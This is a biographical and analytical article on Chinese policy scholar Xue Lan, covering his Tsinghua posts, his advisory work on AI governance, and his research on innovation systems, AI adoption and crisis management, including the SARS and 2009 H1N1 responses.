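# Xue Lan: science-policy scholar, Tsinghua dean and adviser on AI governance

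## Training, university posts and government advice

Xue Lan (薛澜), born in 1959, is a Chinese scholar of public policy. He has spent most of his career at Tsinghua University in Beijing, where he helped run the School of Public Policy and Management (SPPM) from its opening in 2000 until 2018 and then became dean of Schwarzman College, which houses an international master's programme. Since 2019 he has chaired the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee, an advisory body under China's Ministry of Science and Technology.

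Xue has written since the 1990s about the national innovation system, meaning the firms, universities, research institutes, state bodies and rules that together produce and spread new technology in a country. Since 2003 he has also written about crisis management, which covers preventing, preparing for, responding to and recovering from events that threaten a society and demand quick decisions. He is now best known for agile governance, his term for acting early on a new technology with incomplete rules and revising them often.

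### From Changchun to Pittsburgh and back

The Cultural Revolution interrupted Xue's schooling, and he farmed for a time in a county near the Great Wall, an experience he later called "my first university, a social university". When the universities reopened in 1978, he went to the Changchun Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics, in the north-east, to study mechanical engineering. He then worked for three years before leaving for the United States, according to *Global links* (Moody, 2019), a friendly profile in the state newspaper China Daily.

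Xue first went to the State University of New York at Stony Brook, where he earned an M.S. and a Master of Public Administration, according to Brookings, the Washington think tank that lists him as a nonresident fellow. Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia, gives his subjects as technology systems management and public administration, and says he started in August 1985, a date with no official confirmation. According to *薛澜*, his official Schwarzman College biography, he received a doctorate in engineering and public policy from Carnegie Mellon University in 1991, then became an assistant professor at George Washington University, and returned to China to join Tsinghua in 1996.

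Engineering and public policy combines technical analysis with the study of government decisions about technology and risk. Someone trained in it might work out what a pollutant does, how people judge the danger, and what a regulator could do about it and at what cost. Yanran Yang, who took the same doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, works on risk communication, risk perception and decisions about energy and environmental change, according to Stanford University's *Yanran Yang*. Rank Lev's *Shaping the Research That Informs Inclusive Policy* (2020) reports that another student, Octavio Mesner, combined the degree with a doctorate in statistics and data science out of an interest in chains of cause and effect. Xue kept up the interest in risk, and in 2018 he and Xu Jianhua published a Chinese translation of a book on risk trade-offs in environmental health.

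His post at George Washington was likewise split between the department of engineering management and the Elliott School of International Affairs. Back at Tsinghua, he also worked at the Development Research Academy for the 21st Century, rising from researcher to executive director. His contact with the country's leaders goes back to this period. In 1996 they received a group of Chinese who had studied abroad, and four of them, including Xue, later joined the staff of SPPM, according to the school's Chinese prospectus, *清华大学公共管理学院*, of about 2017.

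### The School of Public Policy and Management

In the 1990s, China had many officials but few places that taught administration as a subject. Political science had earlier disappeared from the universities and had to be restored. Jilin University's *Introduction* to its school of public administration traces the school to a 1983 department, the first in political science after that restoration, and to a college of public administration that opened in December 1993. Tsinghua SPPM's *About SPPM* calls the Tsinghua school the first graduate school of public policy in China, a claim that, given Jilin's dates, depends on the word "graduate".

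Huang Daogong, a former student quoted in the prospectus, says that in ten years as a county head and county party secretary he had relied on experience and scraps of knowledge he had taught himself. A prospectus would naturally quote only grateful students, but his complaint is specific and easy to believe.

The remedy was the Master of Public Administration (MPA), a professional degree for people already in work. In 2000, SPPM was among the first schools allowed to pilot it. Applicants need at least three years of work after a first degree. Some apply on their own, and others are recommended by a ministry or by a provincial organisation department, the party office that manages officials' careers. Students can study on evenings and weekends, or come to Beijing for four blocks of five or six weeks, one each term. By July 2017 about 1,750 people had taken the degree. Short courses reach far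 more people. The school now puts the number of officials in its executive training at over 80,000. Any influence SPPM has had on how China's officials think will have come mostly through these courses, but the school publishes little about them beyond that total.

It also teaches foreign students. It started a master's degree in international development in 2007, and in 2008 the ministries of education and commerce commissioned an English-language MPA for officials from developing countries.

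From early on, the school was designed partly to advise government. At the time of the prospectus, more than 80% of its teaching staff led consulting projects for national or local government, and the school runs research centres jointly with central agencies. A deputy head of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's main economic planning agency, was an adjunct professor at the school, and a senior official of the party's top economic policy office directed the school's centre for planning research.

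It is harder to say how much of this was Xue's doing. According to Baidu Baike, he was associate dean from 2000 to 2002 and executive associate dean from 2002 to 2007. His Tsinghua SPPM staff page, *XUE Lan*, confirms that he was dean from 2008 to 2018. An executive associate dean at a Chinese university usually handles daily business, so he probably played a large part in running the school well before he became dean. But he was at most a junior member of the leadership when the MPA licence came, and the credit for it belongs to the university and the state.

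In July 2013, during Xue's deanship, the school's MPA was accredited by NASPAA, the American-based network of public affairs schools. According to Tsinghua SPPM (2026), it was the first programme outside the United States to be accredited. It was accredited again in 2022 under his successors. IPPA's *School of Public Policy and Management* reports that the school came first for research and academic reputation and second overall in the national appraisal of 2013. The prospectus also gives the two first places but says only that the overall result was among the best. The school has more than fifty professors and lecturers, so these results cannot be credited to Xue alone. His colleague Hu Angang created one of its best-known products, a series of reports on China's national conditions that the prospectus describes as an important reference for central decision-makers.

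Most of the work that carries Xue's own name concerns public administration as a discipline. He was editor-in-chief of a series of eight translated classics in the field, published from 2004 on. He served as vice-chair of the national committee that guides MPA teaching, and he is co-convener of the group that assesses public administration for the Academic Degrees Committee of the State Council, China's cabinet. Those posts gave him a say in how other universities taught the subject. Qiu Yong, then Tsinghua's president, praised his modesty, tolerance and tenacity and credited him with marked progress in the school's affairs, but did not mention any specific decision he took.

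### Schwarzman College and the AI institute

Xue moved to Schwarzman College in September 2018. Stephen Schwarzman, the head of the American private equity group Blackstone, founded the Schwarzman Scholars programme on the model of the Rhodes scholarships at Oxford, and the first students arrived in 2016. The programme offers a one-year master's degree in global affairs, taught in English and free to admitted students. Moody counted 135 students from 38 countries in the third intake, about a fifth of them Chinese. Students take courses on leadership, global affairs and China, and visit companies, local governments and non-profit groups in one part of the country.

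Xue is dean, but Schwarzman chairs the programme, a separate director manages it, and an admissions team chooses the students. In Moody's interview, Xue discussed the teaching and field visits and said there were no plans to expand. He justified the college by saying that other countries understand China less than any other large power, and that a year in Beijing can weaken the "stereotypes or stylized summaries" foreigners arrive with.

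Critics have seen the same arrangement as a channel for influence. In 2013, when Schwarzman announced the gift, the press reported concerns about interference from Beijing. Later criticism focused on the programme's ties to the United Front Work Department, the Communist Party organ that cultivates support outside the party. The 2013 concerns predate Xue's deanship by five years, and the later criticism would fall on any dean of the college. He still held the post in October 2026, when *人工智能全球治理的现状与机遇* (2026), his article on the state of global AI governance, was published under his title as dean.

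The college gave Xue an international platform, and in April 2020 Tsinghua added one for AI by approving the Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG). Xue became its head, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, became chair of its academic committee. I-AIIG is a university-level institute, separate from SPPM and the other schools. Its *Overview* gives its aims as research on global AI governance, more influence for Tsinghua, and "intellectual support for China's active engagement in this arena". The last aim means that the institute is not neutral, though it can still study international rules carefully and its foreign partners include Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon and the Technical University of Munich. Its first annual forum opened on 18 December 2020 with the United Nations Development Programme as supporting organisation, according to Tsinghua University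 (2020).

### The professor as adviser

Xue is a scholar-adviser, a recognisable type in Chinese politics. Scholar-advisers are professors who keep their university posts and also sit on bodies that the state creates, staffs and consults. They differ from civil servants, who can issue instructions, and from outside critics, who choose their own subjects but have no guarantee of being heard.

As well as advising government, Xue has studied China's think tanks. In 2007 he published *Think Tanks in Transitional China* with Zhu Xufeng, whom Tsinghua University now lists as dean of SPPM. In 2018 the two published *Embracing scientific decision making* with Han Wanqu, an article on the rise of Chinese policies towards think tanks. "Scientific decision making" is a stock phrase in Chinese politics that roughly means deciding on the basis of expert evidence. President Hu Jintao used similar language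 at Tsinghua's centenary in 2011, when he called on universities to act as think tanks.

Xue described the job himself that year in Tsinghua SPPM's *Prof. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University lectures twice at the study sessions* (2011). He argued that universities bring together more disciplines than any other institution, and that a policy on housing or climate needs several at once. He also said that experts should argue over a policy while it is being formed, and that scholars should exchange views with policymakers often so that their advice improves. According to the same article, SPPM's recommendations rest on objective analysis and are "not necessarily fully consistent" with the government's current views, which is why independent think tanks are needed.

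So the adviser has to be close enough to be useful while remaining detached enough to disagree. Xue's career is a fair test of whether one person can do both, and the best evidence comes from the Politburo study sessions, where an outside expert or official lectures the party's top leaders on a chosen subject. He has given three of these lectures, though some accounts count two because they stop at 2011 or leave out the first. At the first, in 2003, he spoke alongside a physicist and the chief expert of China's disease control centre on trends in science and technology and their use against SARS.

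The 2011 session dealt with strategic emerging industries, the new sectors that the government had chosen to promote. Xue and Feng Fei, an official of the State Council's research centre, described world trends, other governments' support measures and China's existing strengths, and then made suggestions. The leaders discussed home-grown innovation and new energy, and Hu gave a speech.

Xue has described how he prepared for the 2011 lecture, which was organised by the NDRC, an agency with which SPPM already ran a joint research centre. His team of teachers and graduate students started from their existing research, but the agency's departments also supplied "plenty of materials and guidances", and there were several rounds of discussion with officials and experts. This process gave the NDRC ample chance to remove surprises. The lecture could still have contained an unwelcome suggestion, but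 outsiders cannot check because the text is not public. The lecture shows that Xue easily meets his own test of closeness to government, but it is not evidence of his detachment.

The third lecture, on 29 November 2019, was about China's system for managing emergencies. The Tsinghua SDG Institute, where Xue is co-director, reports that he explained the subject, made suggestions and took part in a discussion. *习近平主持中央政治局第十九次集体学习* (2019), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, gives only the conclusions of the party leader, Xi Jinping: better risk assessment and early warning, stronger rescue teams including air rescue, more technology, and a system for investigating major disasters and accidents afterwards. Some of these may have been Xue's proposals, but they may equally have been in Xi's draft before the lecture. A study session shows that the leadership wanted to hear a particular expert,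 or wanted it known that it had, but not that the expert changed anything.

His standing appointments are less visible but perhaps more important. He is a counsellor of the State Council, a post that advises the central government but has no executive authority. The prospectus also lists him as a member of the expert committee for the 13th Five-Year Plan, which covered 2016 to 2020, and The Org's *Xue Lan*, a third-party company profile, adds the State Council's expert group on emergency management. Members of such groups learn early what the government is worried about, and can suggest a term or raise a problem before officials have settled on an answer.

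### The standing of the Expert Committee

Xue began advising on AI before the Expert Committee he chairs took up AI governance in 2019. In November 2017 the science ministry launched the government's AI development plan and set up a 27-member Strategic Advisory Committee to advise on what to build. Most of the members were engineers and scientists from the two national academies. Murphy's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* shows that Xue was one of only two members listed simply as professors.

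Sources disagree on when the committee started and who started it. New America's *Translation* (2019), which draws on Xue, reports that the science ministry set it up in March 2019, while Liu's *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (2019), written for the state broadcaster CGTN, gives February. The plan's Promotion Office, which brings together 15 ministries and commissions, held its yearly meeting on 15 February, so the decision to create the committee may date from then and its first work from March. The committee's own *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019) names the Promotion Office as the founder, but the science ministry leads the plan, so the two accounts of who founded it largely agree.

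New America lists seven committee members: Xue, four other academics, and one person each from the online retailer JD.com and the facial recognition company Megvii. Their task was to research policy recommendations and find areas for international cooperation. That task gives the committee no power to make binding rules, license products or fine companies, although Liu calls it "the AI branch of the Chinese government".

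The committee's publications fit that reading. It issued eight principles for AI in June 2019, and China Daily's *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications* (2019) quoted experts who saw them as a framework to instruct scientists and lawmakers, despite the word "regulate" in the headline. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* as a central government document but describes them as aspirational. A set of ethical norms followed in September 2021, which the science ministry's *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021) presents as guidance for people and organisations that work with AI.

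In June 2020 Xue said that more companies had written internal policies based on China's AI principles, though he was assessing his own committee's work and gave no figure (Dou, 2020, *China's AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee's Head Says*). He looked to government legislation and regulation, and to the companies themselves, for stronger protection of users' data. At a Shanghai conference he said that rules on the ownership and use of data were "still to be improved", which the South China Morning Post's *Data privacy concerns weigh heavily* reported as a call for better regulation. The remark was a limited public criticism, directed at a gap in the rules but not at the people responsible for it.

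Xue's committee gives advice, while some other bodies write rules. In December 2024 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology created a technical committee to draft and revise industrial standards for AI, according to Xinhua's *China establishes technical committee to further AI standardization* (2024). Xue's committee is also not the only advisory panel, so a ministry that dislikes one panel's advice can consult another. In November 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, announced its own AI Experts Committee, with Alibaba Cloud founder Wang Jian as chief expert (Jiang and Cao, *Wuzhen Summit*, 2024).

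As chair, Xue does seem to have influenced the choice of ideas. The last of the eight principles is headed "agile governance", and in August 2019, two months after the committee published them, Xue and Zhao Jing published an article in a Chinese administration journal on the move towards agile governance in emerging industries. Official Chinese texts seldom show one adviser's influence more clearly than this, though six other people helped draft the principles.

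The question of Xue's independence concerns companies as well as the state. The Org's *Xue Lan* lists him as an independent non-executive director of SenseTime, one of China's best-known AI companies, and of the software company Neusoft. "Independent" here means independent of the company's management and main shareholders. If the listing is right, Xue chairs the committee that advises the government on AI and also sits on the board of a company that the advice affects.

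## Research on innovation policy

Xue's writing on innovation is based on a distinction between doing research and benefiting from it. Research spending is an input, and an invention is only one possible result. A national innovation system has to link research to practical benefits. This requires firms that can recognise and build on useful results, universities that train their engineers, institutes that do work no firm will pay for, banks willing to lend, and rules on patents and competition that make the effort worthwhile. A country can double its research budget and still buy its best machines abroad if its laboratories and factories rarely work together.

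Melaas and Zhang (2016), in *National Innovation Systems in the United States and China*, a literature review from Tufts University, describe how research was organized under China's planned economy. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and several large universities did the basic research, while public institutes did most of the applied work. Their links with industry were weak, so knowledge spread slowly to the firms that could have used it.

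### Three assessments, 1997 to 2008

Xue took up the reform of China's innovation system soon after he returned from the United States. His case study, *A historical perspective of China's innovation system reform*, appeared in the Journal of Engineering and Technology Management in March 1997. The state had begun the reforms in the mid-1980s by giving research institutes incentives to work for economic development, according to Xue's 2021 lecture slides, *Transition from STI Policy to Innovation Policy* (STI here stands for science, technology and industry). It also cut the institutes' funding, and many set up companies to replace the money.

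Melaas and Zhang cite the 1997 article and three later works to support the view that heavy central planning, inconsistent policies and perverse incentives persisted, but that reform had started to change them. A perverse incentive could arise, for example, when an institute depends on selling its own products, because it then has little reason to transfer its technology to a factory that will compete with it. A case study is well suited to identifying such a mechanism, though it cannot show how common it was.

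In *Will China Become a Science and Technology Superpower by 2020* (2006), Xue and Nancy Forbes, an American science policy analyst, used the national innovation system as their framework for answering the title's question. The Chinese government had just published a 15-year plan for science and technology. According to Xinhua's *China maps out plan for science development* (2006), the plan aimed to make China an innovative nation by 2020 and a world power in science and technology by the middle of the century, thirty years after the date Xue and Forbes were considering.

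Their evidence was mostly about institutions, judging by what Melaas and Zhang cite them for. Some of it was encouraging, since Deng Xiaoping's reforms had loosened central control and in 1995 the state had created a leading group to coordinate science, technology and education. But industrial networks had uneven standards and little transparency, and the state still supplied much of the research capital and managed the institutes. Many companies that universities had spun off performed badly, some amid corruption scandals, although new rules seemed to be helping. The reorganisation of the institutes was also incomplete, which left private firms short of basic research to draw on. Meeting spending targets would not by itself fix any of these problems.

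In *The prizes and pitfalls of progress*, an essay in Nature, Xue (2008) argued that China's rapid rise in science would not necessarily make it a leader in innovation, because a developing country probably gains more from applying knowledge than from producing it. China's research spending had grown by about 20% a year since 1999. Its papers in the Web of Science, an index of mostly Western journals, had increased from around 10,000 in 1994 to more than 70,000 in 2006, or from just over 1% of the world total to almost 6%.

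Xue's best argument was that the more China spent on research and published, the harder its own people would find it to use the results. Papers in Chinese journals did not really count towards promotion, as a biologist newly back from America learned from a colleague at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Researchers therefore sent their good work abroad, to expensive English-language journals that few people in China could regularly read. The roughly 8,000 Chinese-language journals got weaker submissions, which lowered their standing and led to even weaker submissions. Machine translation has since removed much of the language barrier, but not the subscription fees or the promotion rules.

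Xue also worried that scientists in poorer countries were copying the priorities of rich ones. After the United States launched its nanotechnology programme in 2001, China and many others followed, while public health, water, food security and pollution also needed attention. He wanted governments to balance frontier science against domestic needs, pay for translation services and press the indexes to include good local journals.

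The essay is weaker on what Xue called indigenous research. He wanted more tolerance for work that does not fit the international model, such as traditional Chinese medicine and the amateur earthquake-prediction stations of the 1960s and 1970s. Some people claimed that unofficial methods had predicted the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, but if enough people make enough predictions, one will look right afterwards. Xue said that science must be separated from pseudoscience but offered no test for doing so.

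### China's record in 2020 and 2026

The 2006 plan set a target for research and development (R&D) spending to exceed 2.5% of GDP by 2020. An OECD working paper called this "extremely ambitious", since spending would have to grow by at least 10–15% a year. The share was about 1.4% in 2006. According to Xue's updated slides, *Transition from STI Policy to Innovation Policy* (2022), it reached 1.76% in 2010, short of an interim goal of 2%, and 2.44% in 2021, still slightly below the 2020 target.

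R&D spending had also shifted toward industry, as called for in the innovation-system argument. Industry's share rose from 35.3% in 1986 to 60.4% in 2001 and 76.9% in 2021. University enrolment rose from 10% of the age group in 2001 to 57.8% in 2021.

Foreign observers used the word "superpower" before the deadline. A column in The Japan Times (2018) concluded from US government science statistics that China had become a scientific and technical superpower or was about to. *Wake Up, America* (2023), by the Washington think tank ITIF, stated in its subtitle that China was overtaking the United States in innovation capacity. ITIF built two indexes, only one of which adjusted for the size of each economy, and much of the disagreement about China results from that choice. A country of 1.4 billion people can lead the world in total output while its typical firm is far behind the frontier.

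In 2021 Xue listed "regrets" alongside China's successes: a gap in critical technologies such as chips, strong manufacturing without strong brands, low overall productivity, and unfinished reform of public institutions. He concluded that research bodies had become more productive, but that the innovative capabilities of Chinese firms were "still lagging behind in general". By 2022 he was also complaining that people exaggerated China's innovation power. This supported his argument against American export controls, which rest partly on fear of that power, but his 2021 list came from a lecture mostly about domestic policy.

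The evidence for 2026 is thinner. China rose one place to ninth in a global innovation index announced at that year's Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing, a strong position but not yet a leading one (AcademicJobs, 2026). In April 2024, Xue said that the gap with the United States in large language models was widening and that many of China's 130-odd models were repackaged foreign open-source systems, according to a translation of his speech in the newsletter Geopolitechs (2024). His assessment is too old to show where Chinese models stand now.

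By 2020 China was a superpower in the volume of its research but not in the general ability of its firms, and its ninth place in 2026 suggests that it has kept climbing without reaching the top. Xue's framework predicted this unevenness well but does less to explain the speed of China's progress. Many of the faults he named in 2006 were still on his list in 2021, yet China still caught up a long way, so either they did less harm than he thought or the country's scale made up for them. The warning in the Nature essay has held up better. At a 2025 conference, the education scholar Rui Yang argued that the model behind the rise of China's universities was now holding them back, and called for more attention to knowledge and less to output (HSE University, 2025).

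### Backing industries before their path is clear

Strategic emerging industries, the subject of Xue's 2011 Politburo lecture, pose a harder problem than catching up. They are "strategic" because the state thinks the country's future growth or security depends on them, which gives it a reason to act early and on a large scale. But because they are still "emerging", nobody yet knows which designs, firms or markets will win. The state may well put the money in the wrong place, and its support may keep a poor design alive after a better one appears.

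Melaas and Zhang cite research which found that Chinese support for wind and solar power was very effective at creating markets and providing capital. It also found that when the government drives technical change, through its own purchases or by creating a market, policy leaves less room for anything beyond incremental improvement. A buyer has to specify what it wants, so it can only ask for things it can already imagine.

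Xue has co-written two books on these industries, published in 2015 and 2019, and Tsinghua University also lists his papers on wind turbines, industrial robots, solar cells and OLED displays. Several of the papers use patents to measure how far China trails the leaders, or combine patent data with roadmapping, which lays out the likely sequence of technologies, products and markets. These methods suit a country that is catching up, because it can use the leaders' patents to see where a technology is heading, which a country at the frontier cannot do.

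What remains is trial and error, and this is how Xue describes Chinese policy in general. The government tries a measure in a few cities or zones, watches what happens, and extends it if it works, as it did with the first five coastal areas it opened to foreign trade. He uses the familiar Chinese phrase about crossing the river by feeling for the stones. The method limits the cost of a mistake, provided that officials are willing to end a failed experiment, and a city with a new factory and several thousand jobs will not want to. (How to regulate such industries is a separate question, and it led Xue to agile governance.)

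In his 2024 speech, Xue applied the same thinking to AI. He said innovation in China still moved in one direction, from academic research to engineering to products, when research, engineering and the market needed to continually influence each other. Geopolitechs reported that he also complained of poor data, impatient investors and American limits on chip sales.

### The 2026 speech on AI in society

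Two years later, at the same annual conference at Tsinghua, Xue widened the argument from producing AI to using it. He began the speech, published that July in *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (Xue, 2026), with a view he rejects, technological determinism, which holds that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. Applied to AI, this means that better algorithms, larger models and more computing power will bring economic and social gains more or less by themselves.

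Xue objected on empirical grounds that, outside a few sectors, successful large-scale adoption "remains the exception", and that many companies have spent heavily for returns far below what they expected. He gave two examples. AI was reported years ago to read medical images more accurately than doctors, but hospitals still have to decide who is responsible when a patient's life is at stake. And California's utilities regulator told him on a research trip that self-driving technology was ready for long-haul trucking, where it could reduce accidents caused by tired drivers, but that the drivers' unions would delay it. The trucking example depends on the regulator having been right that the technology was ready; otherwise, the delay had an ordinary technical cause.

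Xue replaced determinism with coevolution, the idea that technology and society shape each other. For example, Google steers AI towards finding information, banks steer it towards managing risk, and the European Union's data protection law limits what data anyone can use. The result is a sociotechnical system, which consists of a technology and the infrastructure, institutions, organisations and habits that make it usable.

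Xue's main example was the car. For the first ten or twenty years after Karl Benz built his prototype, the car developed more or less in isolation. The engine worked, but the world around it was still set up for carriages. Rich people drove for amusement and status, and everyone else kept using horses.

From about 1910 to 1945 that changed. Ford cut the price of the Model T from $850 to $300, which brought it within reach of many middle-class families. (Xue says Ford introduced the car in 1913, but it appeared in 1908; 1913 was the year of the moving assembly line.) Carriage roads did not suit cars, so governments built better ones, starting in 1916 in the United States. People could then drive further and needed petrol stations on the way. Families who could not pay at once needed loans, and owners needed insurance. Constant accidents would have made the roads useless, so licences, traffic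 lights and traffic laws followed. Each addition made owning a car more worthwhile, and the extra demand encouraged further additions.

After the Second World War, the car began to change how society was organized. American families moved to the suburbs and commuted, and shopping malls and supermarkets grew up around them. Countries that burned more oil than they had came to depend on those with plenty, which also changed international politics.

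The story shows that a car is of little use without roads, but it is weaker evidence against determinism. In the decisive period, the cheap car came before the roads, loans and licences, which is roughly what a determinist would expect. Xue discussed only the American suburb, and a better test would compare countries that had the same cars but built different cities.

He then compared AI to the car, likening today's language models to early engines that need three kinds of support. The first is physical: chips, data centres, storage, fast networks and electricity. The second is institutional, and covers who owns data and may pass it on, who is liable when a system fails, and how to audit and certify systems. The third is common standards for calling on a model, which would work like traffic signals. He named no counterpart to car loans or car insurance, although liability for a wrong diagnosis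 is the sort of risk that insurers price.

The last heading is organisations and culture. Xue argued that a company will gain little from adding AI to its existing workflow and has to redesign the work, dividing tasks between people and machines while people keep the final say. In his 2024 speech, he had given the example of a factory run by the machinery maker Sany, where efficiency rose by 185% and the production cycle fell from 30 days to 7 after it applied AI. Culture includes education, trust and attitudes to risk. Xue saw a cultural advantage for China because international surveys find its public relatively positive about AI.

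From this he concluded that competition in AI may depend on whole systems, and that the winners will combine computing infrastructure, rules for data, organisations able to change and a culture of trust. His premises show that each part is necessary, but not that institutions, organisation and culture are "equally important" to technology, as he claims. If many countries can write a liability law but only two can train a leading model, the model still sets those two apart. The conclusion also suits China, where the public is enthusiastic about AI and access to the best chips is restricted.

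Xue gave no figures to show how far large-scale adoption is still the exception, though he cited analyses by unnamed consulting firms. His two examples were medicine and trucking, where a mistake can kill someone and almost any new technology would spread slowly, so they are poor guides to adoption in an accounts office or a software company.

The claim also depends on what counts as adoption. Many employees may use a chatbot while few companies have redesigned their work around one, and Xue would count only the redesign. His argument predicts disappointing returns, but returns would also be disappointing if the models were not good enough yet. In that case, better models would improve returns without any new institutions.

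A determinist could reply that AI is improving much faster than the car did, and that AI can help build what it needs to be useful, whereas a car could not lay roads. An AI system can write the software that connects it to a company's records and help redesign the workflow. It also runs on computers and networks that most offices already have. If models become able to do whole jobs, a firm may not need to work out a careful division of labour between people and machines. Xue's argument is stronger where other people have to agree. Improving a model does not settle who pays for a wrong diagnosis, and the drivers' union would have more reason to fight self-driving trucks if they worked better.

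## Research on crisis management

Researchers use the word "crisis" more narrowly than most people do in ordinary speech. Charles Hermann, a pioneer of the field, defined a crisis as a situation that threatens the main goals of the people in charge, gives them very little time to respond and tends to develop in ways that surprise them. *公共危机管理*, a set of teaching slides from Tsinghua University Press, gives his definition alongside one from public administration, in which a crisis threatens a society's basic values and norms and forces leaders to make critical decisions under time pressure and great uncertainty. An event can meet one definition but not the other. If a governor hides an outbreak for a month, for example, it threatens society from the first day but may not threaten the governor at all.

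Xue uses "crisis management" broadly, to include risk management and emergency management. A risk is the possibility of harm before anything has happened, such as a virus passing to people from live animals in a market. A house fire is an emergency but seldom a crisis, because the fire crew has put out hundreds like it. A handful of unexplained pneumonia cases may do less damage that day and still be a crisis, because decisions must be made before anyone knows how the disease spreads. In *如何协同福利体制与应急体系*, an article on linking welfare and emergency systems, Zheng and Han (2020) distinguish the three kinds of management by aim: risk management deals with the source of the trouble, crisis management sets up early warning, and emergency management gets the event under control.

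### Why a changing society has more crises

Xue wrote his book on crisis management with Zhang Qiang and Zhong Kaibin, who both received their Tsinghua doctorates after it appeared. It came out in Chinese in May 2003, during the SARS epidemic. SARS had become a national emergency only that April, so they had probably written most of the book before then.

The English edition of *Crisis management in China* (Xue, Zhang and Zhong, 2022) argues that the country's transition made crisis management a major challenge for Chinese governments. The argument is roughly that under the planned economy, a state factory housed its workers, paid for their doctors and monitored them. When the factory closes and the workers leave for the cities, they lose this support and supervision, while the courts, insurers and inspectors that do these jobs elsewhere are still new or weak. As a result, more goes wrong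 and fewer people are in a position to notice.

Other Chinese scholars made much the same case. *Crisis and the Characteristic Analysis of Social Crisis in China* adds that a more connected economy is also more fragile, so a small incident can set off a general crisis if nobody deals with it early. This is the main reason responding after the event is not enough. A health department can trace the contacts of ten patients in an afternoon, but with ten thousand patients it has to close the city. In *China's Management of Environmental Crises*, on which Xue and Zhong commented, Suttmeier (2011) argued that China should reduce risks as well as respond to emergencies, and that this would require different incentives and responsibilities in both state and society.

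The claim that transition produces more crises is hard to test, because a country that is opening up also reports more of its disasters. The count would rise even if the number of disasters did not. "Transition" also makes the trouble sound temporary. The editors of *Twenty-First Century*, a Hong Kong journal, blamed the crises on a lack of fair institutions and a government whose own reform had lagged behind the market. They thought that repression and cash payments could not fix this, so on their account the crises would continue however rich China became. Xue's explanation is easier for officials to accept, which may have helped it reach them, but he says less about what they would have to give up.

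### The system built after SARS

SARS, a severe pneumonia caused by a new coronavirus, first appeared in Guangdong province in late 2002. According to RSIS (2009), a Singapore school of international studies, the government went from denial to cover-up to panic, and unofficial estimates put the cost at 1% of mainland China's GDP. Part of the problem was a lack of preparation. *Fast response helps ease flu threat* (Wang and Cui, 2009) quotes Li Qun of China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention as saying that "the people, resources and information system were not ready". Officials who did know about the outbreak also had reasons to keep quiet, which was much harder to fix with money.

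Chinese officials call their emergency management system "one plan and three systems". The plan sets out what each body should do in each kind of emergency. The three systems are the institutions that take charge, the procedures for passing on warnings and orders, and the laws that give officials their powers and duties. A general national plan dates from 2005 and the Emergency Response Law from 2007. The law's first listed purpose is to prevent and reduce emergencies, according to PreventionWeb's *The disaster and emergency management system in China*, so on paper at least China had accepted the argument for acting early. For disease, the central piece was an online system that let hospitals report cases to the national CDC without waiting for the city and the province to pass them on.

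Zhong, Xue's co-author, helped draft both the plan and the law, and Zhang, another co-author, sat on the task force that launched the national system, according to the publisher's page for their book. Xue's advisory work included the 2019 Politburo lecture, but no published source traces a provision of the plan or the law to him.

He later studied how well the system worked. In *Managing the Unexpected*, Lu and Xue (2016) examined several recent Chinese crises to find out what helps or hinders joint sense-making, the process by which separate organisations reach a common understanding of what is happening. For example, if a hospital has eleven patients with pneumonia, a laboratory has an odd test result, and a market inspector knows that several stallholders are ill, only someone who hears from all three can recognise the outbreak.

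Lu and Xue found four obstacles: too little professional training, plans that did not match the events, a lack of accountability, and no unified leadership. An official whom the party has recently moved into the emergency office may not recognise a warning. Doctors following a plan written for known diseases will look for those diseases. An official who stays silent faces no penalty if no crisis follows, and without a common leader the hospital, the laboratory and the inspector may never share information. A study of a few cases can identify such obstacles but cannot show how often they occur or which matters most. Still, it was fairly harsh for a government adviser to conclude, after thirteen years of system-building, that the plans did not fit and that nobody was clearly answerable.

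### The evaluation of the 2009 flu response

The system's first big test was H1N1, a new influenza that spread from Mexico in the spring of 2009 and turned out to be mild. On 27 April China set up a joint mechanism of 33 departments under the health ministry, with eight working groups and an expert committee, according to *2009 H1N1 influenza response in China*, slides from the International Association of National Public Health Institutes. Until 10 July, officials tried to contain the virus by stopping every chain of infection. After a passenger on a flight from Mexico was found to be infected, they tracked down the 166 fellow passengers who had stayed in China and quarantined them across 18 provinces, but none turned out to have the virus.

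Xue and Zeng (2019) present *A Comprehensive Evaluation on Emergency Response in China*, their book on the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, as the first third-party evaluation of such an event in China. It first appeared in Chinese in 2013. The term "third-party" overstates their independence, because Zeng Guang was head of epidemiology at the national CDC, one of the main agencies under evaluation. Tsinghua University also lists him among the people of its crisis research centre, where Xue was chief scientist. Xue had already told Wang and Cui in May 2009, when the mainland had four confirmed cases, that China had struck "a very good balance in effective control and social cost".

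The design was nevertheless ambitious. A polling company went door to door and questioned 3,262 randomly chosen residents across the country. The team telephoned 893 patients and 646 of their close contacts in Beijing, Fujian and Henan. It also surveyed 519 staff of 31 disease control agencies and 243 medical staff at 29 hospitals. In addition, it interviewed World Health Organization (WHO) officials in Beijing and read the foreign press.

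| Question | Group | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with the central government's response | Public | almost 92% |
| Satisfied with local government's response | Public | 85% |
| Satisfied with the national response | Close contacts | 84% |
| Satisfied with the national response | Patients | 65% |
| Thought the strictness of the measures appropriate | Public | about 50% |
| Thought the response a success | Disease control staff | 95% |
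| Thought the results in proportion to the resources | Disease control staff | 67% |
| Thought the strictest legal category necessary | Disease control staff | 44% |

Approval is high, but it falls as people get closer to the measures or answer a more specific question. Nearly all the disease control staff called the response a success, yet fewer than half thought that China had needed to manage a mild flu under the rules for Class A diseases, the category for plague and cholera. Some of the headline figures are also weaker evidence than they look. Xue and Zeng reported that 96% of the public had confidence in the central government's ability to handle emergencies, a figure that combines people whose trust had stayed the same, people who trusted it a little more, and people who had not trusted it before but now did. They list no answer for people who trusted it less than before.

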